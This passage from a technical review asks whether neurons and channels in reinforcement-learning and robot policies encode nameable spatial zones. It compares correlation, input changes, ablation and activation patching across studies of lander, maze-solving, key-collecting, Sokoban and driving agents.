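Features may also track how an attempt is going. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, found an OpenVLA feature for which 29 of the 30 attempts that activated it most strongly failed. They had a second model describe what happens when such features activate, then tested the descriptions on new clips. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the descriptions averaged 0.76 and shuffled descriptions 0.58. One description, which mentions carrying an object "left toward the basket", scored 0.89, but shuffling lowered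 its score by only 0.04, so the score is not evidence that the feature has anything to do with "left".

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) distinguish reactive features, which describe the present, from predictive ones, which anticipate later states or actions. They found predictive structure most clearly in policies that predict future images before acting. A predictive feature might correspond to a place the robot is about to reach.

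| Policies | How they learned | What the units mostly follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and HalfCheetah (Wang, Xiao and colleagues) | reward | angle combined with speed, gait phases, stumbles |
| Sorting agent (Tan and colleagues) | copying, then reward | chosen shapes and buckets, probing moves |
| OpenVLA and π0.5 (Swann and colleagues) | copying | memorized episodes, some steps of a task |
| OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA (Ahmed and colleagues) | mainly copying | states of objects, direction of the next movement |
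| OpenVLA (Rogers and colleagues) | copying | stages of success or failure |

Places are missing from the last column partly because hardly anyone looked for them. Most of these studies would not have named a feature for "the left half of the table". A researcher looking for places would also need to limit false discoveries among so many features, as with neurons.

### Does variety in training produce nameable features?

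The training environment may partly determine whether a policy has nameable features. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) proposes the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction "if and only if ..." at that level. The idea is that an agent that sees only a few situations can memorize them, but one that sees many needs features that also work in new situations, and people find such features easier to recognize.

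"Understanding RL Vision" studies an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the layout of each level at random. The agent's clearest features were objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws, which are also what the game varies between levels. Each feature was a weighted combination of channels. In a convolutional network, a channel appears at every image position, so one feature can detect a buzzsaw anywhere and show its location by where it is active. Because the agent always appears in the centre of the image, the feature at a single position could mean "buzzsaw to the lower right of the agent", a nameable region that comes from the design of the network.

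To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven numbers of levels, and two researchers judged the features of every agent. Averaging their figures gives:

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

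The overall rise is large, but between 100 and 1,000 training levels, the agents got better at new levels while their features became no easier to interpret. The judgements were also noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher counted 52.5% of features as interpretable and the other counted 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues add that the judges could partly guess the number of levels and stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

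The robot policies seem to support it, since the share of general features was about four times as high with DROID as with the less varied LIBERO. But Swann and colleagues used a different classifier for each data set. For example, a feature might appear in 30% of episodes, switch on 1.5 times in each, have a peak strength of 0.5 and stay on for a tenth of the episode each time. Their published formulas give it a 35% probability of being general under the LIBERO classifier and 53% under the DROID one. It would therefore count as memorized in LIBERO and general in DROID, so part of the difference between the data sets may come from the classifiers.

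In the standard lander task, the pad is always at x = 0, so position relative to the pad and position on the screen are the same. The hypothesis suggests an experiment to separate them. A researcher could move the pad between episodes, give the network the locations of both the pad and the craft, and check whether neurons' activity comes to depend on the distance to the pad. If it did, "left of the pad" would be a better name than "left side of the screen".

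### If no neuron has a name

The failure to name any neuron would not show that a policy lacks regions. Take the craft on a rail once more, with position x and velocity v between −1 and 1, and a controller with two neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x + v + 2)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − v + 2)

Suppose the push is 4 − h₁ − h₂. Both neurons are on in every state, so the push simplifies to −2x. The controller pushes left when the craft is right of the target and right when the craft is left of it. It controls the craft poorly because nothing damps the motion, but its two zones depend only on position and are easy to name. These zones can't be seen in either neuron alone, because each neuron depends equally on position and velocity. A search for formulas would describe both neurons as always on.

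Claims that a policy has no nameable units therefore need as much care as claims that it has them. The vocabulary may lack the right word, the required score may be too high, or the search may examine individual neurons when the concept is represented by a direction that combines several neurons.

Researchers can test whether a method would have noticed a region by planting one. They add an artificial unit that is on exactly when the lander is low and to the left, mix it into the layer with a random rotation, and run the full search. If the method can't recover the planted unit, its failure to find real ones is only weak evidence that none exist. Ahmed and colleagues include a similar check in their code, which tests whether the autoencoder recovers planted directions.

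Even if a method that passes this check finds no units, the policy's behaviour may still divide by place. A researcher can settle this without naming anything inside the network. They take many positions that the lander visits, vary its speed, angle and rotation at each within the range seen in flight, and record how often the chosen engine changes. If it changes at most positions, the policy doesn't choose its actions by spatial zones, even if some of its neurons match a place closely. If it rarely changes, the behaviour does divide into zones, even if every neuron is a mixture.

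## Changing activations to test a spatial reading

Varying a lander's speed and tilt at each position can show whether its behaviour divides by place, but not which neurons produce the division. To find that out, researchers have to change the network's activations and see what the agent does. They have done this with agents that solve mazes, push boxes, drive cars and walk. Some edits redirected the agent every time, while others had no effect.

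### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

1. Correlation: record the neuron's activation and the agent's position, and check whether they vary together. The neuron may really follow something that happens to accompany position, and later layers may ignore it.
2. Changing the input: move the agent and see whether the activation and the action change. This shows that position affects the neuron, but it also changes every other neuron that depends on position.
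3. Removing the neuron: set its activation to zero while the input stays the same. This can show that the policy needs the neuron, but not what the neuron stands for.
4. Setting the neuron to a chosen value: leave the agent where it is, and give the neuron the activation it would have somewhere else. If the policy uses the neuron as a sign of position, the action should shift towards the one that suits the other place.

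A policy with two neurons shows how the second and third tests can mislead. Take a craft on a rail at a position x between −1 and 1, with the target at 0. Its neurons are

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x + 3)

The craft pushes left when h₁ + h₂ is above 3.2 and otherwise does nothing. In normal operation, it therefore pushes left when x is above 0.1. The table starts with the craft at x = 0.5:

| Change | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Action |
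|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | push left |
| Move the craft to x = −0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | nothing |
| Remove h₁ | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | push left |
| Remove h₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |
| Set h₂ to 3, its value at the target | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | push left |
| Set h₂ to 2.5, its value at x = −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | nothing |

In the second row, the craft moves left, h₁ switches off and the push stops, which fits the name "right of the target" for h₁. But h₂ changes too, and the third row shows that at x = 0.5 the craft pushes left even without h₁.

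h₁ does affect where the craft pushes left, because removing it moves the border from x = 0.1 to x = 0.2. At x = 0.15, for example, the sum is 3.3 and the craft pushes left, but without h₁ the sum is 3.15 and the push stops. The test at x = 0.5 didn't show this because h₂ carries the same information and is large enough there to trigger the push without h₁.

Removing h₂ stops the push everywhere, but this exaggerates the neuron's importance, because h₂ normally lies between 2 and 4 and removal sets it to zero, a value the rest of the network never otherwise receives. If we hold h₂ at 3 instead, the border moves to 0.2, exactly as it did when we removed h₁, so the two neurons contribute equally near the target.

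The last row is the best evidence that the policy uses h₂ as a sign of position. Even this edit is slightly artificial, because h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 2.5 never occur together. The fourth test also doesn't show what normally activates the neuron, so the researcher still needs separate evidence that position alone activates it.

For a neuron in the last hidden layer, the fourth test takes only arithmetic, because the neuron feeds directly into the outputs. Suppose a lander neuron has an activation of 4, and its weight to the left engine is 0.5 larger than its weight to the main engine. Setting the activation to zero reduces the left engine's lead over the main engine by 2. If the lead was larger than 2, the left engine stays ahead. Jiang and colleagues could have done this calculation for neuron 5 when they tested moving the craft across the pad.

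### Removing neurons in blocks

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) used the third test on policies for three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum upright, and swinging up a pole on a cart. The policies had hidden layers of 400 and 300 ReLU neurons. The researchers set blocks of neighbouring neurons to zero, from 5% to 90% of a layer, and recorded how much reward the agent still collected.

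On the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally made no difference. On the two swing-up tasks, most removals of 30% of that layer reduced the reward, but some did nothing and a few increased it. The second layer was more sensitive in both tasks with a cart, where even small removals could sharply reduce the reward. In the pendulum task, removing up to a third of that layer did little harm.

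Meyes and colleagues suggest that the harmless removals involved neurons that the policy doesn't need or whose information other neurons also carry. An unnecessary neuron's name is irrelevant to the agent's behaviour, but the name of a neuron with a duplicate may be correct and important. Removing the suspected duplicates together would help distinguish the two cases.

The researchers also propose that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up, while the second represents how to control the cart. The effects of removing neurons fit this idea, but each task had its own network, and the networks may differ in other ways. A more direct test would be to remove neurons from the first layer of a single network that does both tasks and see whether this impairs only the swing-up.

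The study's correlations show why the first test is the weakest. In the cart-pole swing-up task, removing neurons 100 to 119 made the agent fail, and the remaining neurons then correlated more strongly with its actions. But a failing agent visits different states. If its cart keeps running to one side, many neurons and the action may stay nearly constant or change together, even if no neuron has taken on a new role.

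### Driving single units to produce a movement

Removal can only take something away. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, tried to produce particular behaviours by setting units to chosen values. Their policies receive lists of numbers, like the lander's, and control simulated cars and legged robots. The method works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy for several episodes and record all its hidden units, along with movement variables such as speed, heading and distance from the side of the road.
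2. Divide each recording into short overlapping windows and calculate how strong each frequency is in each window.
3. Match each movement variable with the unit whose frequencies are most similar.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to predict whether raising the unit will raise or lower the variable.
5. Let the agent act while overwriting the unit's output with a constant.

Frequencies alone can't distinguish a place from a speed. If a car weaves so that its sideways position is sin t, its sideways velocity is cos t, and both have the same frequency and strength. The fourth step partly deals with this. It uses the difference in phase p, measured in radians, to calculate

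ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

The correlation ρ is 1 when the signals rise and fall together, −1 when they are opposite, and 0 when they are a quarter of a cycle apart, as position and velocity are in this example. The method multiplies the unit's new value by ρ, so a unit that exactly followed velocity would receive no push if the method had matched it with position.

The researchers trained driving policies in light traffic and tested them on 20 new maps with heavier traffic and obstacles. A person watched and could press keys to set the activations of the matched units. For a policy trained with PPO, these interventions raised the success rate from 75% to 95% and reduced average collisions per episode from 3.37 to 0.05. The person intervened for only about 2.6 steps per episode. Part of the gain came from the person's judgement about when to swerve, but that judgement could help only because the units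 moved the car predictably.

The method also worked on a four-legged robot trained only to walk forward over rough ground. The robot had no sensors for its surroundings, and in a forest of obstacles it covered an average distance of 6.55. When a person steered it through the matched units, the average rose to 16.94, close to the 18.64 of a robot that had vision and was trained to avoid obstacles.

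These experiments show that single units in fully connected policies can have strong and useful effects, but how to interpret a unit depends on the direction of its effect. Raising a unit that stood for "left of the lane's centre" should make the car steer right to correct its position, whereas a unit that makes the car go left when raised works as a command to move left. Li and colleagues assume the second kind of effect, because they treat a unit's value as controlling how fast the matched variable changes. Even a unit matched with distance from the roadside is therefore better described as a control for sideways movement than as a marker for a place.

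### Why maps inside convolutional networks need care

The remaining agents take an image or a grid as input, and their networks are convolutional. Each channel's activations form a map of the image, so a channel that responds to cheese is active wherever the cheese appears, just as the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun is active where there are buzzsaws. A channel's activity would have a location even before training.

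Saying that a channel is active at an upper-left square is a much weaker claim than saying that it stands for the upper-left room. A channel that detects cheese is active at whichever square holds the cheese, whether that square is in the upper left or the lower right. To stand for the upper-left room, the channel would have to be active when the agent was in that room, whatever else the room contained, and inactive when the agent and the same objects were elsewhere.

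A single activation (one channel at one square) has a fixed position. But the region of the state space where it is on consists of all the states with cheese at that square, even those with the agent at the far end of the maze. The equivalent in the lander would be a neuron that responds to the pad's position rather than the craft's.

Convolutional networks can still treat some places differently. The borders of an image look different from its interior, and later fully connected layers can have separate weights for every square. A policy could use these differences to prefer one corner, for example. A map with a bright spot in the corner doesn't show whether the policy has such a preference, so this has to be tested by experiment.

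### Moving the cheese inside the network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that guides a mouse through a maze towards cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right corner. The distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the two routes separate predict the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

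The network has 15 convolutional layers. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each with a 16 by 16 map of activations. The full maze grid is 25 by 25 squares, so each activation corresponds to an area about one and a half squares wide. The researchers looked through the maps and found 11 channels that track the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from a different maze. The most likely action at the point where the routes separate changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The cheese's location clearly matters, but the channels must also carry some other information, because otherwise the 11% would be close to zero.

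A comparison with other channels makes this clearer. The researchers measured how much the action probabilities changed on average over all the free squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels have a larger effect when the location differs, but about 70% of their average effect remains when the location is the same. Mini and colleagues point out that the average may understate these channels' importance because it doesn't distinguish many small changes from a few large ones at critical squares.

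The researchers then changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations. When they set channel 55 to +5.5 at a chosen position, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This is a strong result for the fourth test because the position of the edit predicted where the mouse would go, although the researchers hadn't moved the walls, the mouse or the cheese.

The control was only partial, however. In mazes without cheese, Mini and colleagues scored each target square by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to it. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. For a square ten steps away, these scores would correspond to about a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of getting there without a wrong step. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either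 edit, so other parts of the network must also carry the cheese's location. The edits worked least well for squares far from the route to the top right corner.

#### Is the top right corner a named zone?

The corner is the best candidate for a fixed place in this agent. Mini and colleagues changed each maze so that a path reached further into the corner, and recorded how the layer's activations differed from those for the original maze. Adding this difference to the activations made the agent more likely to go to the corner. If the difference simply measured how strongly the corner attracts the agent, subtracting it should have made the agent less likely to go there, but it didn't. The difference may represent an open path in that part of the maze.

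Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also studied this network's maps and its reactions to altered mazes. Channels in the first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. When the researchers grouped image positions by their activations across all the channels, the outer edges of the maze formed separate groups. Their distinct activations could help later layers determine absolute position, although Trim and Grayston note that they may be only a side effect of convolution.

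Without cheese, the agent had a more than 80% probability of moving up in one maze. In another maze, where left was a step closer to the goal, it had a 96% probability of moving left, so it had not just learned to go up. When the agent was already in the top right corner and the cheese was in the bottom left, it had a less than 10% probability of moving towards the cheese. This counts against the researchers' idea that the agent treats the corner as a first stop on the way to the cheese.

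These are tests of the second kind, so they show that the agent prefers the corner but not which activations are responsible. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, suggests where those activations might be. Many channels in the last convolutional layer can be read as directions, such as "go up" or "go right". Following these directions leads to the cheese when it is in the top right area, but often leads to the top right even when the cheese is elsewhere. The channels in this layer are therefore named for moves, and the preference for the top right appears in the route that the moves form.

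### One map for several targets

A 2026 master's thesis extended this work to an agent that must find several objects. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opens the matching locks and then reaches a gem. Its small network has five convolutional layers.

The thesis put each key and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor and compared the activations along the same walk. The same channels responded to all four targets, and their average activations rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next. The level of activation differed between targets, so a description that records only whether a unit is on would miss most of how these channels distinguish them.

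In a maze with four arms and no locks, the unedited agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key in 94%, while subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52%. The activation level therefore affects which target the agent pursues. But each edit was the same at every square, so this result is not evidence of a spatial code.

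Strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. The spatial evidence comes from a different edit, which set the activations to zero in three of the four arms. The agent then went into the remaining arm in every test, although all the arms were still open. It avoided the edited arms even when the objects were swapped between arms.

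Setting 13 of the layer's 32 channels to zero in an arm was enough to keep the agent out of that arm every time. This result is more convincing than those from some of the thesis's other edits because zero is within the normal range of these activations. The other edits set single channels at single positions to values mostly beyond the highest 0.1% seen in normal play. They show how the network can respond to extreme values, which may not be how it normally chooses a target.

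The thesis also used sparse autoencoders to check whether separate target units were hidden in mixtures of channels. The autoencoders had four times as many features as the layer had channels, but single features still responded to several targets at different levels. This makes it less likely that the shared code was due only to too few channels, though an autoencoder trained in another way might divide the code differently.

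The position of the activations on the map controls where this agent goes. But the experimenter chose which arms to edit, and the network's own marking of an area fades once the agent has finished there, so the arms are not zones that the network had marked out. The closest name for what the network marks would be "still to visit", which can apply to any part of any maze. Most of the findings also come from a single saved version of one network, and the roles of particular channels shifted as training continued.

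### Planned moves on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with three recurrent convolutional layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of an 8 by 8 board.

For each square, the researchers asked whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction, and whether the agent would step onto it and from where. A linear classifier given only the 32 numbers the network stored for that square predicted the answers far better than one given the same square of the original board. Adding the numbers stored for the eight surrounding squares improved the predictions very little, so the network keeps each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

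Bush and colleagues then tried to rewrite the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. On the squares of the short route, they added the classifier's weights for "never" to the stored numbers. At the start of the long route, they added its weights for the required direction. The edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route:

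| Edited layer | Agent's route | Same, with random weights | Box's route | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights are an important control because they sometimes worked surprisingly well. One possible reason is that any large enough disturbance on the short route can push the agent onto the only alternative. Their success varied between random sets, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The learned weights still did much better, especially in the last layer, so their meaning matters, not just their size.

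#### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) studied a similar agent and found they could read much of its plan without a classifier. Some channels are active at the squares from which a box will be pushed right, others at those for down, and so on. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 as path channels, which hold the planned movements of the boxes or the agent.

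The researchers tested the labels by erasing, at each step, what the chosen channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. This kept the activations closer to normal than holding them at zero would have. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

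The researchers also changed activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What they changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action | 98.9% to 99.7% |
| Channels for box movements | 86.3% |
| Channels for agent movements | 53.2% |
| Classifier directions for box movements | 82.5% |
| Classifier directions for agent movements | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that classifiers find information that predicts the agent's behaviour but doesn't always cause it, because they also give weight to channels that merely accompany the plan. The results for agent movements support this, but for box movements the classifier did almost as well as the channels. The agent-movement channels score lower than the others partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

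Classifier directions for the agent's route worked well for Bush and colleagues but poorly here, and differences between the tests may explain why. Bush and colleagues changed the activations for several squares over many steps and offered the agent a clear alternative route, while the test here tried to force a particular action at a single step. The agents also came from separate training runs and saw the board in different formats. A low score in one such test is therefore weak evidence that a representation has no causal role.

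A path channel at a particular square is easy to name, for example "a box here will go right", but the name describes a plan. The same square can have a different meaning a few steps later, because two boxes can cross it in different directions at different times. The network has long-term channels that store the later move until the first is over.

The network's weights also apply the same rules everywhere, extending a planned route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, the agent, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, solved a 40 by 40 level. A code tied to particular parts of the training board could not have worked in the new areas. The researchers found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained from different random seeds, so this result is better replicated than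 most evidence about nameable neurons.

### Causal spatial codes without fixed zones

When researchers changed activations at chosen positions in the maze agent, the key-collecting agent and the Sokoban agents, each agent's route changed to match, which shows that they all have causal spatial codes. These codes give the location of something that can move or change, such as the cheese, an unfinished part of the maze or the next push. None of the experiments found a fixed set of zones, each with its own unit and a name that stays the same across levels. The maze agent's preference for the top right corner comes closest, but it is one favoured destination and doesn't divide up the rest of the maze.

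The lack of fixed zones may partly reflect the tasks. For agents that face a new maze or puzzle every time, "the upper-left room" is rarely a useful category, because what matters there changes with each level. The lander's pad is always in the same place, so fixed zones would be more useful to it. The driving and walking policies have networks more like the lander's, but the edits to them tested control over movement and did not look for zones.

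The fourth test would suit a lander neuron called "low and to the left". When the craft is low and to the right of the pad, the researcher would set the neuron to the activation it usually has when the craft is low and to the left at a similar speed and tilt. If the name is right and the policy uses the neuron, the estimated returns should shift in favour of the engine that would bring the craft back from the left. This shift should be larger than the shift from changing other neurons by amounts that are just as normal for them, and it should appear at many speeds and tilts. Other neurons may outweigh this one, so the researcher should measure the shift even where the action stays the same.
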